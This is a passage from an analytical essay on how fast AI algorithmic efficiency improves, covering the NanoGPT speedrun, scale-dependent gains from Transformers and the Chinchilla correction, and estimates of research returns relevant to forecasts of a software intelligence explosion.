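Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on the science questions and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that techniques such as distillation help more with capable models. Mathematical solvers also improved fastest on problems that had only just become solvable. The average decline across bands therefore depends on how many newly reached, difficult scores it includes.

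The cost of running whichever model scored highest on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the top models have become larger and reason at greater length. When the study held price constant, progress on the science questions was about half as fast.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids most of these problems because its target, hardware and data stay fixed. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) requires entrants to use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed stream of text to train a small language model until its loss on unseen text is at most 3.28. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. At a loss of 3.28, the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27). Entrants must also submit enough runs to show that they did not succeed by luck.

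Jordan gives exact dates for the records up to January 2025, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers the rest of 2025. METR (2026) gives the record for March 2026, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a submission in May. In June, Wang (2026) announced a time of 77.34 seconds, which came from the company Recursive's work on using AI to improve AI.

| Date | Training time | Speed-up since the start |
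|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| 11 October 2024 | 22.3 minutes | 2.0 |
| 3 November 2024 | 10.8 minutes | 4.2 |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 8.9 |
| 26 January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | 15 |
| about October 2025 | 2.33 minutes | 19 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31 |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33 |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 35 |

The first halving took four and a half months, the second 23 days and the third 16 days. The fourth took about 8 to 11 months and the fifth about 5 to 10, because the available dates give only a range for each. Later halvings took longer, with the first three taking less than six months in total and the next two taking 16 to 18.

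The slowdown was not steady. If the two years are split into three periods of about eight months, the time fell 15-fold in the first, 1.3-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the third, for doubling times of about 2, 22 and 9 months. The contest looked finished in early 2025, and a reader of the post on the 20% drop remarked that it had seemed saturated after the first 15-fold improvement but turned out not to be. An S-curve fitted at that point would have put the ceiling much too low.

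The early burst came mostly from existing ideas. METR used an AI model to help classify 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records contained a new invention, the Muon optimizer, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that was later used to train large commercial models. One third of the later records contained new inventions. This resembles CPLEX's burst in 1998. Once entrants had used up the published ideas, they had to find new ones themselves.

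Changes in effort also affect when records are set. Nobody set a record between 6 June and 4 October 2024, so the first halving probably took months because few people were trying. The list omits failed attempts and hours worked. Four of the records up to March 2026 credit both an AI agent and a person, but METR found these contributions similar in depth to typical recent ones by people alone.

Gundlach's post estimates that nearly all of the training speedup came from using fewer floating-point operations, and that better use of the chips made training only about 1.1 times faster. By early 2025, the winning program needed 0.73 billion tokens of text instead of 10 billion. As the runs get shorter, fixed delays such as loading the data will take up a larger share of the time.

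Some of the gains may not carry over to larger models. Jordan tested the October 2024 program, which was about 3.5 times as fast as the original, on a model 12 times the size. Training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a substantial saving, but the improvement of about 2.5 times is smaller than the earlier 3.5, and both models are tiny by commercial standards.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the start date. Counted from May 2024, the contest's doubling time is just under five months. But the starting program still used a design close to that of 2019, so the entrants were partly catching up with five years of research. Spread over 2019 to 2026, the contest's roughly 30-fold gain works out to 1.6-fold a year, or a doubling every year and a half, according to Gundlach's post. Including the tenfold saving from data and how it is used raises the rate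 to about 2.2-fold a year.

A separate calculation by Karpathy, which Willison (2026) quotes, gives a similar result. Training a model at least as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold reduction. Cheaper computing accounts for roughly a tenfold reduction, and other causes account for the rest, about 1.8-fold a year.

### Average rates and changes in the rate

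| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 15 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | from 2012 | 2.5 | 9 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, fixed data | 2019–2026 | 1.6 | 17 |
| Ho and colleagues, many benchmarks | mostly from 2023 | 6 | 4.6 |
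| Gundlach and colleagues, inference | 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 7 |
| Epoch AI, best guess with post-training | recent years | 10 | 3.6 |

All of these estimates suggest a substantial gain every year, and their methods have different weaknesses. The estimates that rely on the fewest assumptions, from retraining and from the speedrun, are also the lowest. An average gain of at least 1.6-fold a year is therefore fairly safe to assume, and two- to threefold seems likely when gains from better data are included. Much higher estimates depend on a few uncertain slopes.

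More recent estimates tend to be higher, but this may not mean that progress is speeding up, because the newer studies also changed the method, the benchmarks and the kinds of improvement they count. Ho and colleagues got 2.7-fold from their recent data with one choice of k, the same as the estimate for 2012 to 2023.

They also tested directly for acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the capability of leading models over time, with the meeting point chosen to best fit the data. Capability rose by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2. The same test wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time in artificial data that had none, so even a result above the threshold would have been weak evidence.

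Capability also depends on compute. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout and k was 0.168, the yearly gain in efficiency would have jumped from 1.8-fold to about 13-fold, which is hard to believe. The faster period includes the first reasoning models, which use extra compute each time they answer. Because F covers only training, the formula counts the resulting gain as better algorithms.

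Longer records are not much better at revealing a change in the growth rate. In a straight-line fit with evenly spread data, cutting the period in half makes the estimated rate almost three times as uncertain. The data on the 231 language models would therefore not have revealed a doubling or halving of the rate. The yearly gain would have had to rise from about threefold in the first half of the period to about thirtyfold in the second for the difference to stand out from the noise.

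A severe slowdown would be easier to see. Hernandez and Brown suggested in 2020 that efficiency doubling only every five years would clearly show that progress had slowed. Even in its slowest eight months, the speedrun improved more than twice as fast as that.

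## How much of the measured gain depends on growing compute

Most of these estimates don't account for algorithms that save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, even though developers have kept making their runs larger. Some of the gains that seem to come from new algorithms could therefore come from a few old ones that saved a larger share as compute grew. Those gains would stop if compute stopped growing.

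### Parallel and diverging curves

A scaling curve shows how a model's loss falls as its training compute rises. Researchers often fit it with the formula

L = E + B·F^(−α)

Here L is the loss, F is training compute, and B and α are constants. E is the loss that even the best possible model would have, because text is not fully predictable. On logarithmic scales, L − E falls in a straight line as F grows, and a larger α makes the line steeper.

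A new algorithm with a lower B but the same α is scale-independent. Its line runs parallel to the old one, so it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it halves the compute needed to train a tiny model to a given loss, it also halves the compute needed for a huge one.

A scale-dependent algorithm saves a larger proportion of compute as compute (F) grows, usually because it has a larger exponent α. If the old exponent is α₁ and the new one is α₂, the old algorithm needs compute proportional to F^(α₂/α₁) to match the new algorithm at F. Dividing by F gives an efficiency gain proportional to F^(α₂/α₁ − 1). With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, for example, the gain grows as F^0.25, so 10,000 times as much compute makes the gain ten times as large. Below the compute at which the two algorithms' lines cross, the new algorithm is worse than the old one.

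### Searching for a 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the algorithms behind a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. That total is implied by the estimate that the compute required halved about every eight months.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Then they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from a change in normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range. The Adam optimizer gave a 1.67-fold gain over a simpler optimizer, a better way of encoding each token's position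 gave 1.44-fold, and a new activation function gave 1.17-fold. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

Multiplying these separate gains together, including the gain from replacing the pre-2017 type of network with a Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its parts don't fit together, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

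Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so estimates of their gains came from other research. Mixture of experts, which splits part of a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, gave a gain of about twofold. Better data gave up to threefold, and better ways of dividing text into tokens gave about 1.6-fold. Combined with the gains from the ablations, these make a total of about 76-fold for small models, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

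### The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction

Before 2017 the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). It reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary of what it has read, so a text of n tokens takes n steps that must happen in order. A Transformer uses an operation called attention, which compares each token directly with all the earlier ones. This takes about n² comparisons, but a chip can do many of them at once.

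Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, argue that all these comparisons add impractical overhead to small training runs but are worthwhile in large ones. Running operations in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce their number, so it cannot by itself explain a saving in FLOP. The Transformer's direct access to earlier tokens probably matters too.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. By the formula above, the efficiency gain grows roughly as F^0.39, or 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the lines to the training runs of 2017 gives a 77-fold gain. A Transformer with early-style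 components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. That difference is so small that even a millionfold increase in compute would not quite double the gain from modern components.

The other important change was in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. With 100 times as much compute, their formula makes the model 29 times as large and the text only 3.5 times as long. In 2022 the DeepMind team that trained the Chinchilla model found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of ten in this example. Later researchers traced the earlier error partly to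 the small models Kaplan's team had studied.

Correcting the error in Kaplan's recipe brings more benefit at larger scales, even though the network stays the same. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the Kaplan and Chinchilla recipes are almost equally efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the Chinchilla recipe is 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about seven times as efficient at 10²³ FLOP. This calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice and later switched, which is unclear for many models.

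### Adding up the gains

By 2023 a typical notable model used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Extending the estimates to that level gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction. The remaining innovations, including the mixture of experts, multiply this by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that total, measured in doublings.

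The 22,000-fold target is still about 6.5 times the total of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues left better data and tokenizers out of that total because estimates of their gains were so uncertain. Including them at threefold and 1.6-fold, as in the total for small models, would raise it to about 16,000. But the 22,000 is also uncertain, so a close match would prove little.

The larger doubt is about extrapolating from small experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objected that an earlier version of the study used them to draw conclusions about training runs with five orders of magnitude more compute. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their ICML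 2026 abstract, which preceded the latest version, gave a total of 6,930. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers well but have hardly tried with LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain. The Transformer's advantage grew nearly fourfold within the range of the experiments, so that growth does not rely on extrapolation. The two scale-dependent changes also accounted for most of the progress under every variation of the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

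Because of scale dependence, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. If developers adopt Transformers with a mixture of experts and then only increase compute, their models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the Transformer's steeper scaling curve gives it a larger advantage as compute grows. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, their efficiency stays constant at twice the baseline. An exponential trend measured from an old algorithm can therefore continue for years without anyone improving on the current one.

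For people with little compute, algorithmic progress has been much slower than the headline figures. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain from algorithms at 10¹⁶ FLOP to be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

### Gains that small models can use

Henry Josephson, who worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, calls the two types of algorithm compute-dependent and compute-independent. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), he estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Small models still benefit from the compute-independent advances.

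Sanderson and colleagues tested several advances on language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 in the table means the change made training less efficient.

| Change to the model | Expected type | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
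| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing data between parts of the attention calculation. Both did less harm in the larger model, as the theory predicts, but neither improved on the unmodified model. FlashAttention rearranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory, which cut training time by up to a third with almost no reduction in the number of operations.

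The supposedly scale-independent gains also changed with model size. Their combined effect fell from 3.48-fold to 1.80-fold when the model roughly doubled in size, which is hard to reconcile with a constant saving. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team stopped training long before the models had finished improving. Still, the result suggests that some advances help large models less than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a possible example, a study that found that filtering the training text helps when compute is scarce but eventually does more harm than good as compute grows.

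Josephson also discusses DeepSeek-V3, whose developers faced restrictions on buying advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on better chips and did not outperform it. Clever algorithms can therefore make up for a large shortage of hardware. But he points out that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is far more than most researchers have access to.

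A broader inventory by Steven Byrnes also finds few large gains from new learning algorithms after the Transformer. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that they have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He lists four other kinds of progress:

- Some methods let a model handle much longer texts. Byrnes thinks they are very important but could not put a number on them.
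- Engineers fit the training program more closely to the hardware. This might bring a 20-fold gain over a careless first version, but such tuning has a ceiling.
- Developers have bought or generated better data.
- Some changes, such as training models to reason at length, let them do new things and are hard to express as savings in compute.

As a check, Byrnes split the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into four factors. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and data 8. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says he has no experience training language models.

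The inventory is more useful for showing how gains can be counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and because they are hard to connect, the share of chip capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. The company might report a 1.5-fold gain from better software, but it uses its chips no better than it did before the purchase, and the added chips are already counted as growth in compute. Byrnes suspects that this double counting inflates an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency grows about fourfold a year.

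### Progress with compute held fixed

Scale dependence matters most for predicting a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software while hardware stays fixed. Forecasters judge how likely one is partly from the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above a certain threshold, progress accelerates. Forecasters usually estimate r from past gains, which developers made while compute was growing quickly.

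Forethought, a research group, used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to calculate how much of the gain depended on growing compute. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. The smaller gain is roughly seven doublings instead of fourteen, so an estimate of r based on it would be about half as large.

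Even a 13-month doubling time is probably too optimistic for future gains, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, which can't be repeated. The size of the gain also depends on the level of compute at which it is measured.

The 13-month figure is based on a constant twofold gain from mixture of experts. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. The estimates differ, but if either is right, an even larger share of past progress depended on growing compute.

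Epoch AI concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than it had thought, though still possible. AI researchers might discover algorithms that scale better than the Transformer, or many scale-independent ones, and they might keep improving the data, which could matter more. Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year with little growth in training compute, and thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms did.

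### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that scale dependence counts against a software intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), he argues that the size of the error depends on how a company measures its progress. Comparing today's models with a network from 2012 includes more than ten years of compute growth, while comparing each new model with the one before includes much less.

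His worked example uses invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a new one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company calculates that matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so efficiency appears to have grown 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If matching that model with the 2025 algorithms would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

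In this example, a 3.3-fold gain is 1.7 doublings a year and a 2.5-fold gain is 1.3, so correcting the error lowers r by about a quarter. This is much less than the halving that Forethought's figures imply, but if r is close to the threshold, it could still determine whether gains speed up or level off. The error shrinks if the company compares its algorithms more often, as Davidson believes AI companies do. If it did so every four months, and both compute and algorithms improved evenly through the year, the overstatement would fall from 33% to about 10%.

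This is a good answer to the objection that companies' own figures are badly inflated. It does not answer the same objection to public estimates that cover a decade or more. It also does not show that researchers would have found the same algorithms without more compute. In the example, the company discovered its 2026 algorithms while it had its 2026 machines for experiments, and testing them later in a smaller run cannot show whether it would have noticed them with its 2025 machines.

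Davidson had earlier suggested that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though the largest training runs had become rarer. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal an advance that depends on scale. If a company's compute were fixed, its experiments could not keep growing unless it took machines from other work.

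Forethought describes this as a series of pools of possible algorithms, each of which opens when compute reaches a certain level. Researchers confined to one level might exhaust its pool. But an explosion that began after another large expansion of compute could start with an unexplored pool, and past progress at smaller scales would be a poor guide to how much that pool contains. Scale dependence could therefore make an explosion more likely once compute is very large. There is direct evidence that past gains depended on compute, but this possibility is speculative because nobody knows what the later pools contain.

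### Measurements that could settle the question

Davidson asks AI companies to publish the comparison in his example, which tests new algorithms at the previous model's level of compute. Repeating the test at several levels would show directly whether the gain grows with scale. Epoch AI wants ablations with larger training runs, and evidence of what happens to progress when researchers have too little compute. The results could change forecasts substantially. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, more than any other factor.

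The tests would also have to cover post-training, which Gundlach and colleagues left out. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity, another way of expressing their loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and reasoning. Perplexity then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, but outsiders can't tell how much of that came from better algorithms without knowing each model's training compute.

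No one has yet run experiments like the LSTM ones on post-training, even at small scale. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, depends strongly on scale. A weak model may never succeed, so training has nothing to reward, and small models also seem to stop improving sooner. This is hard to test because reinforcement learning comes after many other training stages that each affect the result. Its main benefit may also be on tasks unlike those in the training set, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that benefit.

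## Returns to research effort, and when a feedback loop accelerates

Predictions of self-sustaining acceleration are much older than any measurement of AI efficiency. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

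Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued the opposite in a 2011 article, which the online reading list *Existential risk from AI* excerpts. They described a "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists look deeper into a natural system, each further step takes more work because it needs more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They were answering Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that the necessary software would have to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating one, or building an equivalent from scratch, and that a detailed understanding by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively. Language models have since gained many human abilities without any such understanding, so this part of their argument now looks weak. The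 complexity brake doesn't depend on it, because the brake is a claim about research in general.

Good and Allen could each be right about the mechanism he described. Better AI may supply more research while each further improvement requires more research. Whether progress speeds up then depends on whether the supply grows faster than the requirement. In 2013 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's claim as a question about how fast intelligence grows when it is used to produce more intelligence.

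### How much harder ideas get to find

Economists have measured something like Allen's brake. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising substantially while results per researcher fell sharply. Doubling chip density, for example, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (The Register, 2017), reporting on an earlier version of the study, put the decline in the chip industry's research productivity at about 6.8% a year.

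Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues that it is unsurprising for later doublings of chip density to take more people than the first. Density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling therefore had to raise density from 32 million to 64 million times the original level, whereas the first raised it from one to two.

This objection is fair, and one way to address it is to compare the growth in effort with the growth in results. The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Chip density doubled about every two years. Research effort grew by about 6.8% a year, so it doubled about every ten years. Density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5.

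The US economy as a whole had a much lower r than chips did. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production* that between 1948 and 2014 productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27, so doubling research effort raised productivity by only about a fifth. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but r was nearly 20 times as high for chips. Knowing that ideas get harder to find is therefore not enough to tell whether a research loop would speed up.

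Even these figures depend on the assumption that research effort caused the gains. When Erdil and colleagues fitted a fuller model to the data on the US economy, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity had risen together so steadily that 67 yearly observations gave only about as much information as three for separating one influence from another.

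### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Let R be cumulative research effort and A be efficiency, in units that make A = R^r. When efficiency doubles, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers, so research accumulates twice as fast.

To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous doubling, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is

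2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, while if r is below 1, each takes longer. The growth rate of efficiency, g, follows the hyperbolic formula g = kA^e, where A is efficiency and e = 1 − 1/r.

The table applies the formula to a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
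|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 29 months | 148 months | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months | no limit |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.1 months | 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months | 20.5 months |

At r = 1 growth is exponential. At r = 0.8 efficiency keeps rising forever, but a thousandfold gain takes over 12 years, compared with just over three at r = 1.2. An error of 0.2 in r could therefore change a forecast of exponential growth into one of slowing or accelerating growth.

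The formula assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. In practice they may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for the same results. Economists allow for this with a more general equation:

g = θA^(−β)I^λ

Here I is current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort adds to the pace at any one time. In this equation r is λ/β. If I grows in proportion to A, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The threshold is still r = 1, but for a given r, a smaller λ makes the doubling times change more slowly.

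Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses 0.3 as its central value for this exponent, partly to allow for the compute that experiments need. At that value, with r = 1.2, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes nearly 15 years instead of 55 months. An r slightly above 1 would technically produce an explosion, but for years it would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth.

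The threshold also depends on hardware staying fixed. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, the economy reinvests part of its output in capital, and research effort grows along with capital. If output is proportional to capital raised to the power α, growth becomes hyperbolic once r + α exceeds 1. With α = 0.4, an r of 0.7 would be enough.

### Estimates of r for software

Computer chess provides the best data. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its gains in Elo rating into efficiency gains, counting about 99 points as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that Fishtest, the project's shared testing network, completed each day. From 255 data points, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

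This estimate of r is below 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. It also depends on how rating points translate into efficiency. The older rules of thumb, 60 to 77 points per doubling, would raise r to between 1.1 and 1.4, although a figure measured on Stockfish itself is probably the better guide. Counting tests measures the number of experiments, so it gives little evidence about what more researchers could achieve with the same computers.

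The chess data also show that a simple ratio of growth rates can be far off. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which would give an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The ratio works best when effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time, but Stockfish's progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

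For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field. They started with a wide range of possible values for the returns to research effort, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and used each field's data to narrow it.

| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
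|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Only for satisfiability solvers does the interval for r lie entirely above 1, and that estimate relies on a doubtful input. Erdil and colleagues assumed that the solvers' efficiency doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law. The contest between old and new solvers suggests that it doubled every four to five years, which would cut r by more than half.

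The vision estimate has a similar weakness. It treats the nine-month doubling time as exact, although the study that produced that figure gave an interval of 4 to 25 months. The simple ratio of growth rates would be 3.3 with a doubling time of 4 months and 0.5 with one of 25 months, instead of 1.45.

### What counts as research effort

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, added language models to these estimates, measuring research effort by the number of papers on language processing. Their central estimate of r was higher than those for vision and reinforcement learning, and they report a 90% interval entirely above 1. But they put little trust in the result, because counting papers in one field leaves out ideas from others. For example, language models rely heavily on residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a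 network and owe much to work on vision.

Their second estimate used OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, and they assumed that the efficiency of language models grew threefold a year. They weighted compute at about two-thirds and staff at one-third, roughly each one's share of the research budget. Dividing the growth in efficiency by this weighted growth in effort gives an r of about 0.96.

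The estimate of r depends heavily on how compute is treated. If staff alone had produced the gains, r would be about 1.3 on the same data. If compute had produced two-thirds of the gains and then stopped growing, the relevant r for extra AI researchers would be a third of 0.96, or 0.32. Ho and Whitfill point out that the same correction would bring all their estimates below 1.

Their figure for OpenAI may be too low for another reason. The company also draws on outside research, which probably grew more slowly than its own. Counting that research would reduce the measured growth in effort and so raise r. But some outside ideas may help little at the scale of a large company's training runs, so it isn't clear how much of this research should count.

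Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation applies to a research loop. Economists designed it for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but in a software intelligence explosion the input would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes, when in practice they have to wait for experiments to finish. The equation also treats smarter AI as equivalent to more copies of AI, though unlimited copies of GPT-2 would contribute very little to research.

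### Forethought's estimate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had argued earlier in 2025 that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate. Forethought builds on their work. It starts from the vision estimate and adjusts it five times to describe a future in which AI does all the research:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision data | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
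| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves until about 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment changes what r measures: Forethought counts software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. A developer who doubles training efficiency can use the saving to train a more capable model, and Forethought guesses that doing so is worth two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

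The last two reductions are also rough. Forethought lowers the estimate from 3 to 1.7 to allow for scale-dependent progress. It multiplies by 9/16 because another study of image classifiers, which held capability fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months instead of nine. The reduction from 1.7 to 1.2 rests on the assumption that r declines steadily as software approaches a ceiling about ten orders of magnitude away.

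Because the factors multiply, the result depends on every one. The final figure would be about 0.6 without the allowance for more capable researchers, or about 0.8 without the allowance for post-training. Forethought reduces r by only a quarter for fixed compute, arguing that the most important experiments are as large as the leading training runs, so growing budgets haven't allowed companies to run more of them. With a two-thirds reduction, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the final figure would be about 0.5.

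As a check, Forethought also estimates r from efficiency alone, without guessing what greater capability is worth, and gets between 1 and 2. But this estimate omits the three downward corrections in the table, which would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6 if applied in the same proportions. The case for an r above 1 therefore seems to depend heavily on the claim that more capable AI researchers are worth much more than additional ones. That may well be true, but it is much harder to measure than training efficiency.

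Forethought represents this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It spreads probability evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the 58% comes from a judgement about how uncertain to be rather than from a dataset.

### A ceiling for AI software

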